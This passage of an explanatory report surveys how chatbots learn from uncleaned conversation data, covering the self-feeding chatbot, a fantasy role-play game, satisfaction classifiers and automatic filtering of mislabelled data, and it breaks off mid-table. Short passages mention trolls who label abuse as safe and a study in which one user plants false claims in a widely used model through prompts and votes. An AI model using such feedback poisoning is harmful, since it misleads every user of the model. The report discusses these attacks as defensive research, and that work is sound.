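# Training Chatbots on Unfiltered Conversation Data: Noise, Poor Replies and the Value of Automatic Filtering

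## What uncleaned conversation data is and how chatbots learn from it

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in text. Almost all current chatbots run on a language model, a neural network that predicts which words come next. Developers teach the model to converse by training it on records of earlier conversations. Some of these come from people whom researchers pay to chat, and others come from members of the public who use a released system for their own purposes. In both groups, some people mistype, misread the task, answer without thinking or try to make the system misbehave. Unfiltered data is conversation data that still contains the resulting messages when developers train on it.

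Researchers disagree about how much harm uncleaned data does and what to do about it. This matters most for chatbots that keep learning after release. Such a chatbot gathers new conversations every day, and if a developer has to read them first, the developer's time limits how fast it learns.

### Context and reply

Chatbots are trained on pairs made up of a context, which is the conversation up to some point, and a target, which is the text the model should produce next. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built each context by joining the latest messages, with markers showing who wrote each one. Their small model was given only the last two. A message by the person is a human turn and a message by the chatbot is a bot turn. Either can be a target, with everything before it as context, so one conversation yields several examples. Kleine Buening,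 Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, got about 50,000 examples from 14,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models.

During training, software compares the model's predictions with the target text and calculates a loss, a number that grows as the model gives that text less probability. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss. The context influences the predictions, but developers usually mask it, excluding its words from the loss so that the model does not learn to write them. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, describes masking the whole prompt. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that learns only from the assistant's turns in a conversation. A misspelling in the target can therefore teach the model to misspell, while one in masked context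 only influences its predictions.

### Paid workers and live users

A crowdworker is a person paid per task on an online platform, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. In this report, the tasks are chatting with a bot or rating its replies. Deployment data is the conversations and reactions that a released system records while people use it.

Players and paid crowdworkers write about different things. For *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) released a free fantasy game in which players talk in character with bots, and compared the players' messages with crowdworkers' conversations set in the same world. Shuster and colleagues argue that crowdworkers write for pay and not out of interest. The players used "ur" 93 times as often as the crowdworkers and "stab" 8.5 times as often, but used "peasant" and "fields" half as often.

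Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that live users may care more about the conversation than paid workers do but still not enough to give useful feedback, and that some come to provoke the bot. Users' purposes also vary from site to site. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, compared WildChat, where people mostly do everyday tasks, with LMSYS, which was collected from a website where visitors question rival models to compare them. The LMSYS conversations are shorter and contain more edge cases and ill-defined tasks.

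Much of the older research used small talk. Hancock and colleagues, for instance, started from conversations in which two crowdworkers tried to get to know each other. People now use chatbots mainly as assistants. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing make up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. The same three uses still led in 2026, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, although work with images and other media had risen to 7.8% of messages.

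The sources disagree on whether attracting real users is cheaper than crowdsourcing. The fantasy game collected messages at about a fifth of the crowdsourcing price, and all of the money went on advertising to attract players. *Beyond Turing* (2019) describes crowdsourcing as somewhat cheaper than attracting real users. The difference probably depends on whether people want to use the system. Researchers have to recruit users for a prototype one by one, while a popular assistant collects conversations as a by-product of normal use.

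The two kinds of data can overlap. Hancock and colleagues got their results from a simulated deployment, in which they paid crowdworkers to act as users and told them to "talk as you would to a person you have just met".

### Faults in the data

Hancock and colleagues later looked through their conversations and found poor replies, typing mistakes, misunderstood instructions and people who treated a small-talk bot as a question-answering service. Conversations from public deployments also contain hostility. The table gives an invented example of each fault, in reply to a small-talk bot that asks, "Do you have any pets?"

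| Fault | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| Typing mistake | "yes a dgo, shes calld Pepper" |
| Misunderstood instructions | "Polite question, 4 out of 5" (the worker thinks the task is to review the bot) |
| Careless reply | "ok" |
| Off-topic reply | "my train was late again" |
| Use as a search engine | "cheapest flights madrid rome" |
| Hostile message | "shut up you stupid machine" |
| Text from another chatbot | "Pets bring joy and companionship to countless households!" |

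The last of these is new. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones with 250 paid participants and recorded their keystrokes, including copying and pasting. The share of participants whose answers looked machine-assisted ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm any single case with certainty, and they studied survey answers rather than chats. But researchers recruit chat partners on the same platforms, where they have the same incentive to finish quickly.

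These problems are also common in public use. In one large deployment, paid raters judged about a third of the human turns to be bad.

The pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. Random noise consists of independent errors, as typing slips mostly are, while systematic noise consists of errors biased in the same direction. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) built a test with simulated users who label messages as safe or unsafe. Their "lazy troll" adds haphazard labels, through laziness or by mistake, and their "safe troll" marks everything as safe, including abuse. With enough data, the haphazard labels can partly cancel out, but the safe troll's labels cannot because they all push the model towards tolerating abuse.

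### Four ways to learn from one conversation

In a hypothetical four-message conversation, a person writes, "My sister just moved to Oslo," and the bot answers, "I eat toast every morning." The person writes, "Huh? You could have asked if she likes it there." The bot replies, "Sorry! Does she like it there?"

A system can be trained to imitate the human turn. Here the target is the person's complaint, and the context is the news about Oslo and the remark about toast, so the model learns to sound baffled. When a conversation goes better, the same procedure produces good training examples. In their game, Shuster and colleagues used only the players' turns as targets because they assumed that an engaged player writes sensible messages even after the bot has blundered.

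Training a model to imitate the bot's turns teaches it that "I eat toast every morning" is a correct reply to news about Oslo, so it learns to repeat its own mistake. It also learns from the bot's last message, which is a good reply. Anyone who trains on bot turns needs a way to tell good replies from bad ones.

Developers can also train the model to predict the correction. The context is the news about Oslo and the target is "You could have asked if she likes it there." Hancock and colleagues made this a separate task and added a special marker to each correction to distinguish it from ordinary chat. In a sample of 200 corrections, 53% were replies the bot could have used word for word. The others suggested a reply inside a longer sentence, described one ("tell me what your favorite breakfast food is") or listed several options.

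The remaining use treats the person's reaction as a score. "Huh?" counts against the remark about toast, so training makes such remarks less likely. Reactions like this are called implicit feedback because the person gives them without rating anything. Liu and colleagues sort implicit feedback into praise, rephrasing the request, pointing out an error with or without a correction, and asking for clarification. A model's prediction of whether the person was satisfied, based on such reactions, is called a satisfaction estimate. People can also rate replies explicitly. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a public Meta chatbot with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside every message and a menu of reasons for a thumbs-down. Developers can use human ratings to train a reward model, which scores replies that no person has rated.

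A score can apply to individual words in a reply. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks for YES or NO, the bot answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. Their method calculates how likely each word of the reply would have been if the model had seen the complaint beforehand, and gives lower scores to the words that become less likely.

### Why the same fault matters differently

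Copying the human turn makes sense only when both sides of the conversation play the same role, as when two strangers make small talk. The BlenderBot 3 report notes that people give an assistant requests and do not want requests back, so an assistant should answer the human turn rather than copy it. A model trained to copy it becomes a simulated user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) built one on purpose in *Flipping the Dialogue*, using the human turns of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. Their model opens with a request, reveals details bit by bit and ends the conversation at a natural point, which makes it useful for testing assistants but unsuitable as one.

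When a chatbot is trained to copy human turns, a typing mistake in one of them teaches it to misspell. In an assistant's training data, the user's turn is masked, meaning the model isn't trained to reproduce it. The same mistake is then only context for a well-written answer, and the model learns to understand careless typing. A message like "Cheapest flights madrid rome" is noise in a small-talk data set but a normal request in an assistant's logs.

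The effect of hostile messages also depends on how the model uses them. A model trained to copy insults learns to insult people, while one trained on calm replies to insults learns how to respond to them, which is why Xu and colleagues wanted to keep hostile conversations in the training data. Hostile users pose a greater danger when their reactions are used to score the bot's replies, because a troll can praise the bot for saying something vile. A bare "ok" teaches the model to give dull replies if it copies the message, and can be mistaken for satisfaction if the message is used as a score.

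### Where a filter acts and who operates it

A filter is any rule or model that determines which examples to exclude from training. It can act on a single message, a whole conversation or everything a user has written. Removing single messages wastes the least data. In the fantasy game, Shuster and colleagues also tried filtering whole conversations. A model scored how well each of the player's messages fitted the scene, and they dropped the conversation if the total was too low. Ju and colleagues tested removing whole users. If a person's labels disagreed too often with a model's predictions, they removed everything from that person. This catches repeat offenders whose individual messages look harmless, but it also discards the good messages of people who misbehave only occasionally.

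Filtering with fixed rules takes the least effort. Hancock and colleagues first used six text patterns to spot unhappy users. The patterns catch "what are you talking about?" but miss "wrong answer", which one of their crowdworkers wrote. A trained model can recognise wordings that nobody listed in advance. People can also sort the messages. Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers assess each one and took the majority verdict. In developer review, the people who run the system inspect or correct new data before training.

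Every filter needs a way to decide which conversations the system learns from. The decision may come from a model, a user's verdict or a known outcome, such as whether a program that the bot wrote ran. These judgments can be wrong, so Ju and colleagues slipped a conversation with a known answer into their paid raters' work and threw out every rating from anyone who got it wrong.

### Measuring replies and filters

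Many of the experiments report a score called hits@1/20. For each context, the model ranks 20 candidate replies, one that a person actually wrote in that context and 19 random replies from other conversations. The score is the share of contexts for which the model ranks the true reply first, so pure guessing would score 5%. In the fantasy game, a model trained on the players' turns scored 86.05%, compared with 73.96% for one trained on the bots' turns.

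The score depends heavily on how hard the test is. A model that Hancock and colleagues trained on 131,000 examples of human conversation scored 44.7% when choosing from 20 candidate replies and 2.5% when choosing from 10,000. The score also measures agreement with one recorded reply, so a different but equally good reply counts as wrong.

Precision and recall measure how accurate a filter is. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, and recall is the share of all faulty items that the filter flags. Suppose 20 messages in 100 are faulty. A cautious filter flags 10 and is right about 8, which gives a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%. Of the 90 messages left, 12 are faulty. A stricter filter flags 40 and is right about 18, which gives a precision of 45% and a recall of 90%. It misses only 2 faulty messages but removes 22 good ones.

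Real detectors show the same trade-off. The six text patterns had a precision of 91% and a recall of 27%, so most users they flagged were unhappy, but they missed nearly three-quarters of the unhappy users. A classifier trained on 1,000 rated examples reached 84% on both measures. Finding feedback of any kind in assistant logs seems to be harder. When Liu and colleagues rewrote a language model's instructions for this task, recall rose from 27% to 35.9% and precision fell from 76% to 61.1%.

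### Four positions

Hancock and colleagues would use the data unfiltered, because most deployments will contain similar noise and a chatbot that learns from its own conversations should not need a developer to clean them first. Ju and colleagues would use software to find and remove bad data before it does harm. Xu and colleagues pay people to judge a sample of the messages, and train a reward model on those judgements to assess the rest. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave the conversations unchanged and change the training method, so that the model learns from what the user's next message reveals about its last reply.

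## The case for using the data as it comes

The oldest of the four positions is that a chatbot should learn from its conversations without anyone cleaning them first. Hancock and colleagues argued for it in 2019, and Shuster and colleagues added stronger evidence a year later with their fantasy game. Both groups trained better chatbots on messages that no developer had corrected, but they also used software to leave out some messages, which narrows their case.

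### How the self-feeding chatbot learns

A chatbot has most of its conversations after its developers have finished training it, and Hancock and colleagues wanted to train on those conversations too. Two existing approaches tend to fail. A model that trains on its own replies repeats its mistakes. A model that asks for help whenever its confidence is low has to judge its own replies, which a poor model does badly. Their self-feeding chatbot relies on the person's reaction instead.

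They started from PersonaChat, a collection of small talk in which pairs of crowdworkers play invented characters. Removing the character profiles left them with 131,438 training examples. Their chatbot ranked 127,712 replies taken from those conversations and sent the top one, rather than composing its own. The model was tiny by later standards. ParlAI's *Self-feeding Chatbot*, the web page that accompanies the released data, gives the training time as about ten minutes on a single graphics processor.

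The researchers first trained the chatbot on 20,000 of the human-human examples. Crowdworkers then chatted with it and rated each of its replies from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a 1 as dissatisfied and a 3, 4 or 5 as satisfied, and discarded the 2s to keep the groups apart. They used 1,000 of these ratings to train a classifier that estimates satisfaction from the latest messages as a number between 0 and 1.

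Next they gave the chatbot to crowdworkers who acted as ordinary users. After each message from the person, the classifier made its estimate. If the estimate was above 0.5, the system stored the message as a training target, with the preceding conversation as context, and the chat continued. If it was below 0.5, the bot apologised and asked what it should have said. The system stored the answer as a target for the separate task of predicting corrections. The bot then thanked the person, cleared the conversation history and asked for a new topic. From time to time the researchers retrained the model on all the data collected so far.

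In one recorded conversation, a person asked the bot about the last mistake it had made, and the bot answered that it had a toothpick business. The person objected, the bot asked for a correction, and the person wrote "told me about a recent mistake." The model then learned to predict those words in that context. The correction describes a good reply, but nobody would say it in a conversation.

Raising the threshold above 0.5 produces more corrections and fewer replies to imitate, but the bot also interrupts the person more often. At 0.5, the bot gathered about one correction for every two imitated replies. It collected its first 40,000 corrections in 17,250 conversations, and a retrained version collected 20,000 more.

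### What the researchers left in and what they took out

Hancock and colleagues did not clean the crowdworkers' conversations, although they later found in them the poor replies, typing mistakes, misunderstood instructions and search-engine questions described earlier. They left these in because most deployments would probably contain similar noise and because they wanted a procedure that "truly does not require developer intervention". They also argued that even an awkwardly phrased correction depends on what the conversation was about, so learning to predict it trains a model in many of the skills that ordinary conversation requires.

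The study's data was unfiltered in the sense that no person or program looked for crowdworker errors, but the satisfaction classifier decided what each message would be used for. A misspelled or lazy reply from a contented person went into the training data, while "what are you talking about?" normally did not, because it triggered a request for a correction. According to ParlAI's page, the system also automatically removed the failed reply, the complaint and the bot's apology from the context before storing a correction, so that what remained looked like a normal conversation.

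When the researchers turned off the classifier's filter and let messages from dissatisfied users back into the set of 60,000 imitated replies, hits@1/20 fell by 1.2 points for a model with 20,000 human-human examples and by 0.6 points for one with all 131,000. With all 131,000 examples, the 60,000 filtered replies had raised the score from 44.7 to 45.0. Without the filter, it would have been about 44.4, slightly worse than with no deployment data. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the small loss may be chance. But there is no sign that unfiltered imitation still helped once the model had plenty of human-human data.

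Training on the bot's own turns lowered scores much more. Adding about 33,000 of them as targets cut the smaller model's score from 30.3 to 19.3. Keeping only turns with a satisfaction estimate above 0.5 raised it only to 22.7. With all 131,000 human-human examples, the score fell from 44.7 to 39.0 without the filter and to 40.4 with it.

Hancock and colleagues tried to build a better filter for bot turns by training a classifier to pick out only the replies that people had rated 5. Even with more than 34,000 training examples, its precision never exceeded 70% at any setting that found at least a tenth of those replies. Bad replies are easier to detect because they provoke a few common complaints, whereas excellent and mediocre replies are both followed by ordinary conversation. To tell excellent replies from mediocre ones, the classifier would have to know which reply fits the context, which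 is what the chatbot was still learning.

### How much the chatbot improved

The table shows hits@1/20 for models trained on different amounts of human-human data, averaged over 20 training runs. The standard deviation within each group of runs was between 0.4 and 0.8 points.

| Human-human examples | No deployment data | With 60,000 imitated replies | With 60,000 corrections | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
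| 20,000 | 30.3 | 35.4 | 37.8 | 39.7 |
| 40,000 | 36.2 | 37.9 | 40.6 | 42.0 |
| 60,000 | 39.1 | 40.2 | 42.2 | 43.3 |
| 131,000 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 45.8 | 46.3 |

Deployment data helped at every size, but by 9.4 points at the top of the table and only 1.6 at the bottom. The smaller gain is still useful because further improvement takes a lot of data at that level. On an older version of the PersonaChat test, where the models scored around 50, Hancock and colleagues found that each extra point took tens of thousands of human-human examples.

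Imitated replies account for little of the gain in the last row. With 131,000 human-human examples, adding 20,000 imitated replies gave 45.5 and adding 60,000 gave 45.0, so tripling the amount did not help. One possible reason is that all the deployment data came from conversations with a bot trained on only 20,000 human-human examples. A better bot would have made different mistakes and had different conversations.

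On average, 20,000 corrections helped about as much as 60,000 imitated replies. The scores were 35.0 and 35.4 respectively in the smallest model, and 45.4 and 45.0 in the largest. The result surprised the researchers because nearly half of the corrections they sampled would have made no sense if the bot had sent them word for word. Their explanation is that each correction deals with a mistake the bot has just made, while an imitated reply comes from a moment when the conversation was already going well.

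Another experiment supports this. The researchers compared 40,000 corrections given to one version of the bot with a set of the same size, half of which came from a retrained version. Training on the mixed set produced a score of 37.1, compared with 36.7 for the other set, a small difference but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.027). The newer corrections dealt with mistakes the bot was still making. Newer replies for the bot to imitate brought no such benefit.

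Imitated replies also helped less than ordinary human-human examples. Adding 60,000 of them to the smallest model's training data gave 35.4, while adding just 20,000 more human-human examples gave 36.2. The crowdworkers' faults may explain part of the difference, as may the contexts, in which one of the two speakers was a bot that often produced nonsense.

### How well the classifier read people's reactions

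The whole procedure depends on noticing when people are dissatisfied, so Hancock and colleagues compared several ways of doing it. They reported precision, recall and F1, which combines the two into a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a method cannot score well by flagging everything or by flagging only the most obvious cases.

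| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in the bot's top-ranked reply | 39% | 99% | 0.56 |
| Small gap between its top two replies | 38% | 100% | 0.55 |
| Six hand-written text patterns | 91% | 27% | 0.42 |
| Classifier trained on 1,000 ratings | 84% | 84% | 0.84 |
| Classifier trained on 5,000 ratings | 94% | 82% | 0.88 |
| Classifier trained on 40,000 ratings | 96% | 84% | 0.90 |

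The first two methods use the model's own uncertainty. At their best settings, about six in ten of their requests for a correction would have been unnecessary. When the researchers required at least half of the requests to be justified, the methods caught only 4% of the bad replies. A model's confidence is often low even when its reply is good. If someone mentions seafood, the bot can reasonably say it loves it or hates it, and a model with two good replies to choose from can have the same low confidence as one with none. The classifier's task is easier because it uses the person's reaction after the mistake.

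More ratings reduced the false alarms but left recall at about 84%, so about one dissatisfied message in six still went undetected. In one published conversation, a person told the bot that its last message had nothing to do with what they had said, and the bot went on to describe how it straightens its hair. It had not asked for a correction, so its estimate of the person's satisfaction must have been above 0.5, and under the procedure's rules the complaint became a reply to imitate.

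A classifier trained to identify bad replies in crowdworkers' conversations may be much less accurate on conversations with the public. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) trained such a classifier without any examples from the public's conversations with BlenderBot 3. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on good replies and on bad ones, was about 95% on crowdworker conversations but about 60% on the public's, where guessing would score 50%. The crowdworkers had been told to explain what was wrong after every bad reply, whereas members of the public had no such instructions, and many of them presumably just changed the subject or left.

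### The missing comparison

Hancock and colleagues showed that training on uncleaned conversations is better than training on no new conversations. They did not train a second chatbot on a copy of the same data with the typing mistakes corrected and the careless replies removed, so their results don't show how much, if at all, those faults lowered the score. The second chatbot might have scored the same 39.7 or several points more.

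The chatbot's design also protected it from some of the faults. During deployment it could send only replies from the original PersonaChat conversations, so a later user's spelling mistake could affect how it ranked those replies but could never appear in its messages. A model that composes its own sentences could learn to repeat such mistakes.

The test used only conversations between people, and nobody chatted with the finished bots to see which was better to talk to. There was still an improvement in a harder version of the test, with 10,000 candidate replies instead of 20, but the scores were very low. The share of true replies ranked first rose from 0.8% to 2.0% in the smallest model and from 2.5% to 2.8% in the largest.

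The amount of deployment data was also modest. ParlAI's page lists 131,923 human replies collected from conversations with the bot, and the experiments used 60,000 of them. Hancock and colleagues expected a real deployment to produce at least a hundred times as many examples as the original training set. If one message in ten were faulty at that scale, the faulty ones alone would outnumber the original examples ten to one. Their experiments could not show whether the results would hold up under those conditions.

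### Learning from corrections since 2019

Hancock and colleagues recognised that imitating human turns might not work when the person and the bot have different roles, but they expected corrections to remain useful in such cases. Later experiments give their view some support.

Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, asked crowdworkers to get help from search-equipped chatbots with tasks such as finding recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. After a bad reply, the workers wrote a comment on what was wrong and, in some cases, a better reply. People judged 33.2% of one chatbot's replies good. Training it to predict the comments raised that share to 37.0%, while training it instead to produce the better replies raised it to 40.3%. The gap was smaller with a stronger chatbot, whose share of good replies rose from 49.3% to 51.3% with comments and to 52.2%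 with better replies.

Shi and colleagues repeated the first of these experiments with a fifth of the ratings and corrections, and predicting comments made the chatbot worse. Its word-level F1 score, which measures how many words its replies share with replies written by people, fell from 14.4 to 13.1, whereas it had risen from 14.4 to 15.5 in the earlier experiment. Training on the better replies alone raised the score to 16.2.

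The difference may come from the smaller amount of data or from how the models told the two tasks apart. Xu and colleagues added special markers to the comments, as Hancock and colleagues had done, while Shi and colleagues describe only a context and a comment. The markers could matter a great deal, because without them a model may learn to make complaints such as "That's a quick topic change!" itself. The self-feeding chatbot faced less of this risk because it asked people what it should have said, and about half of them answered with a usable reply.

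Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) later adapted this idea for assistants in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*. They trained a model to write a draft, predict how the user would respond, and revise the draft if the predicted response sounded dissatisfied. The user sees only the final version. The training target for each prediction was the user's actual response to that draft, so the model learned to write human turns, which it uses to check its work. On a set of hard mathematics problems, it reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 74.1% for the same model trained only by rewarding good results. With the same reward, adding the prediction task also cut the number of replies users had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing.

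Another language model played the users in these experiments, using reference information about each task. The results are good evidence that a model can learn from predicting people's reactions, but they provide little evidence about how well this works when people are careless or confused.

### Three rounds of a fantasy game

The self-feeding chatbot talked only to paid participants, but Shuster and colleagues wanted players who took part for fun. Their game is set in LIGHT, a medieval fantasy world for which crowdworkers had earlier written about 111,000 messages of dialogue. A player and a bot each get a character and a location, such as a goat and a mountain lion on a cliff, and exchange six messages each. A model called the dungeon master awards the player stars for staying in character. The player can then move to a new place, wait for another character, take a new role or stop.

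The researchers trained the first bots on the crowdworkers' messages alone. They added 50,982 messages from first-round players for the second round, and another 180,010 from second-round players for the third. By then more than 13,000 people had played. Only the players' messages served as training targets, and nobody corrected them. The system had some protection against hostile players, because a safety classifier checked both sides' messages and the researchers vetted the bots' possible replies for offensive language in advance.

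The bots improved in every round. On a test made from players' conversations, hits@1/20 rose from 81.61 to 84.60 and then to 87.63. On a test made from the crowdworkers' conversations, it rose only from 87.12 to 87.72 over all three rounds. Most of the gain therefore came from learning how players talk, which is what a bot in the game needs.

Shuster and colleagues also measured whether people wanted to keep talking, which Hancock and colleagues could not. In the second round, players chose to start another conversation 68% to 75% of the time, depending on the bot. Training on players' messages raised this share by 1.3 percentage points, give or take 0.7. Training the bots not to repeat themselves added 2.6 points, and steering them away from generic replies added 2.5. A larger model made fewer mistakes but lowered the share by 3.2 points, apparently because people found it boring. So the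 players' data made the bots more enjoyable, but by less than some changes that needed no new data.

### What the players' messages cost

Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) explain in *Dialogue in the Wild*, the published version of the study, how they arrived at a fifth of the crowdsourcing price. They aimed their Facebook advertisements at people interested in online and role-playing games, and divided the cost by all 462,000 messages in the resulting conversations. Bots wrote half of those messages, but only the players' messages made good training targets. The price per player message was about two-fifths of the crowdworker price.

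Players' messages were also more useful per example than crowdworkers' messages. With the same number of training examples, a model trained on players' messages scored 83.59, and one trained on crowdworkers' messages scored 80.63. Reaching 80.63 would have required spending more than eight times as much on crowdworkers as on advertising. The full collection of players' messages gave a score of 85.95, while the same money would have bought enough crowdworker dialogue to reach about 77.5. Training on both kinds together gave the best score, 87.2.

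All of these scores come from a test on players' conversations, which favours training data from players. The comparison also leaves out the cost of designing and running the game, and of the crowdworkers' messages that the first bots needed before anyone would play with them. Even so, an eight-to-one advantage is large enough to cover substantial extra costs. A developer who can buy new messages cheaply also has less reason to pay to clean old ones.

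### Better data taught more, but removing the worst did not help

Not every player took the game seriously, and the dungeon master's stars gave the researchers a rough measure of who did. The dungeon master model compared each message with thousands of other possible replies and awarded it one to four stars for how well it fitted the scene, so a finished conversation scored at least 6. About 84% of conversations scored more than 6, and 4% scored less because the player left early.

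Shuster and colleagues sorted the conversations by score and took 10,000 examples from each level. They then trained a model on each set combined with the crowdworkers' messages. The higher the score of the added examples, the better the model did on players' conversations. The same was true on crowdworkers' conversations, although the differences were small. The model reached 86.59 with examples from conversations that scored 6 and 87.11 with examples from those that scored 16.

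The researchers found that removing the low-scoring conversations hurt the model's performance instead of improving it. A model trained on everything scored 87.06. This fell to 86.69 when they removed conversations with a score below 6, and to 85.38 when they removed those below 9.

The stricter cut lowered the result even though it removed the kind of conversation that the test did not contain, since Shuster and colleagues built the test from complete conversations that scored 9 or more. That choice of test weakens the finding that models learn more from high-scoring data, because some of the advantage may come from the data's resemblance to the test. The drop from 87.06 to 86.69 calls for some caution, because it is large for the loss of 4% of conversations, most of them cut short, and the researchers gave no margin of error. The drop to 85.38 is harder to put down to chance.

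### How both findings can be true

The two experiments tested different things. In the first, every model received the same number of added examples, so a low-scoring example took the place of a high-scoring one. The second experiment removed low-scoring examples without replacing them.

Suppose a model learns one unit from a good example and 0.3 units from a poor one. It then learns 10,000 units from 10,000 good examples but only 3,000 from 10,000 poor ones, so the good set is much better when the two are the same size. However, a model trained on 90,000 good examples and 10,000 poor ones learns 93,000 units, and removing the poor ones reduces this to 90,000. In practice, a model learns a little less from each further example, but removing an example still helps only if the example does more harm than good. Many of the players' worst messages were presumably dull or abrupt but still related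 to the scene, so a model could learn something from them.

The self-feeding chatbot's results fit the same account. Corrections that nobody could have used word for word still taught the model something about the context. Removing the bot's own turns helped, as did removing the complaints. Most importantly, Hancock et al. and Shuster et al. agree that the bot's mistakes are worse training targets than anything people typed.

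Labelling each example by its source can sometimes replace filtering, because a model can then learn from poor replies without copying them. In the published version of the game study, Shuster and colleagues trained models that compose their own replies and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the true reply a higher probability. Perplexity was 12.05 after training on players' messages, 15.15 after training on the bots' messages, and 12.34 after training on both. The researchers then labelled each example to show whether a player or a bot had written it, and always gave the finished model the player label. This lowered perplexity to 12.10, almost as good as training on players' messages alone.

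Poor data can still do harm when training time or model size is limited. A poor example takes up time that could go to a good one, and a small model has limited room for what it learns. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied this in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from general text. They trained models of different sizes on a sample of unfiltered web pages and, separately, on each of five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text.

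Their smallest model, with 15 million adjustable values, did better when trained on four of the five filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long they trained it. Models with 330 million or more did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version once they had trained for long enough. They then added documents with the words in random order, which hurt small models but eventually helped larger ones, probably because the shuffled text still showed which words occur together. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better at telling the two kinds of text apart, which would give it the same advantage that the labels gave the game's models.

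Other studies of filtering have less clear results. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) varied how much of the best-rated text to keep and found no clear trend as the amount of computing grew. *FineVision* (2025) describes a large collection of images with accompanying text. Cutting its lowest-scoring examples generally did no better than using everything. The paper attributes this only to its own quality scores and cites other projects where selection helped. A filter can fail because the poor data was useful, or because the score picked out the wrong examples. The same doubt applies to the dungeon master's stars, which measured how well a message fitted the scene and may have missed other faults.

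None of these studies of images and web pages involved chatbot users, whose errors can take forms rarely found in web text. Mohri and colleagues say their approach could fail on false text that looks exactly like good text, though they found little of it on the web. In a chatbot's records, such text might be a fluent but wrong correction, or praise for a bad answer. A model can learn to treat scrambled words as a separate kind of text, but it can't use wording to tell a plausible false correction from a true one.

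## The case for removing bad data automatically

Keeping a bad example makes sense only if the model learns something useful from it. Ju and colleagues studied examples that teach the opposite of what the developer wants, such as an insult that a user has marked as safe. Someone who mislabels one insult on purpose will probably mislabel others, and they argue that this pattern makes such people identifiable. Software can compare everything each user of a popular system has written, which would take human reviewers far too long.

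The danger is greater when developers train on users' votes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that one ordinary user can plant false claims in a model that everyone uses, using only prompts and votes. Kleine Buening and colleagues, who would leave the conversations unchanged, acknowledge that their training method cannot by itself tell well-meant from hostile feedback.

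### A test with known trolls

To measure how well a filter works, Ju and colleagues needed data in which they knew which labels were wrong. Their test, SafetyMix, trains a classifier on labels from simulated users. The messages came from a pool of 30,000 that crowdworkers had written for an earlier project, a tenth of them unsafe. Half are ordinary messages, and the crowdworkers wrote the other half to be difficult for a classifier, for example by being offensive without swearing.

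Each experiment used 200 training messages, about ten per user, and another 24 for deciding when to stop training. The researchers kept the set small because the task would otherwise have been too easy. Half of the users were helpers, who label everything correctly, and the other half were trolls of a single type. The researchers tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, 900 safe and 100 unsafe. They gave the safe and unsafe groups equal weight, so a classifier that labelled everything safe would have a 50% error rate.

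The standard troll, called a label-flipper here, writes ordinary messages and gives 80% of them the wrong label. When half of the users are label-flippers, about 80 of the 200 labels are wrong. Training on all 200 gave an error rate of 31%, compared with 4% when every user was a helper.

### Checking the data against itself

Hancock and colleagues needed separate ratings to train their satisfaction classifier in 2019. Per-example removal doesn't require trusted ratings, because it uses one part of the data to check another. The software divides the training messages into several parts, sets one aside and trains a classifier on the rest. It then drops each message in the set-aside part where the classifier's prediction disagrees with the user's label. It repeats this until it has checked every part. A classifier trained on the remaining messages then checks the 24 extra messages in the same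 way, and the software trains the final classifier on the messages that are left.

This works only if correct labels outnumber wrong ones. Even then, the checking classifiers are trained on some wrong labels and make mistakes. When the data included label-flippers, per-example removal removed 68% of the wrong labels, but 43% of the messages it dropped had been labelled correctly.

Per-user removal uses the same comparison but drops every message from anyone whose labels are disputed too often. This also discards the fifth of a label-flipper's messages that are labeled correctly. The combined method drops all messages from the worst users, then removes individual disputed messages from everyone else.

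### A trust score for each message

Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, in which a user's record counts for or against each message without deciding the matter alone:

score = α × trust in this message + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other messages

Trust in a message is the probability that the checking classifier gives to the user's label. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The software removes messages whose score falls below a threshold. The table shows five messages from an invented user.

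| Message | User's label | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| "you lot ruin everything" | safe | 0.55 |
| "I planted tulips today" | unsafe | 0.10 |
| "shut up, idiot" | safe | 0.10 |
| "what time is dinner?" | unsafe | 0.20 |
| "lovely weather today" | safe | 0.80 |

Suppose α and the threshold are both 0.5. Judged alone, the first message would score 0.55 and pass. The user's other four messages have an average trust of 0.30, which lowers the first message's score to 0.425, so the software removes it. The remark about the weather scores 0.52 and stays, despite the user's poor record. If the first message had come from someone whose other messages averaged 0.90, it would have scored 0.725 and stayed.

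Setting α to 1 ignores the user's record, which makes the method the same as per-example removal. (The paper gives this value as 0, which does not fit its own formula.)

### How much the filters recovered

The table shows the final classifier's error rate, in per cent, for four types of troll and for helpers alone.

| Method | Helpers only | Label-flippers | Haphazard labels | Everything marked safe | Only unsafe messages, marked safe |
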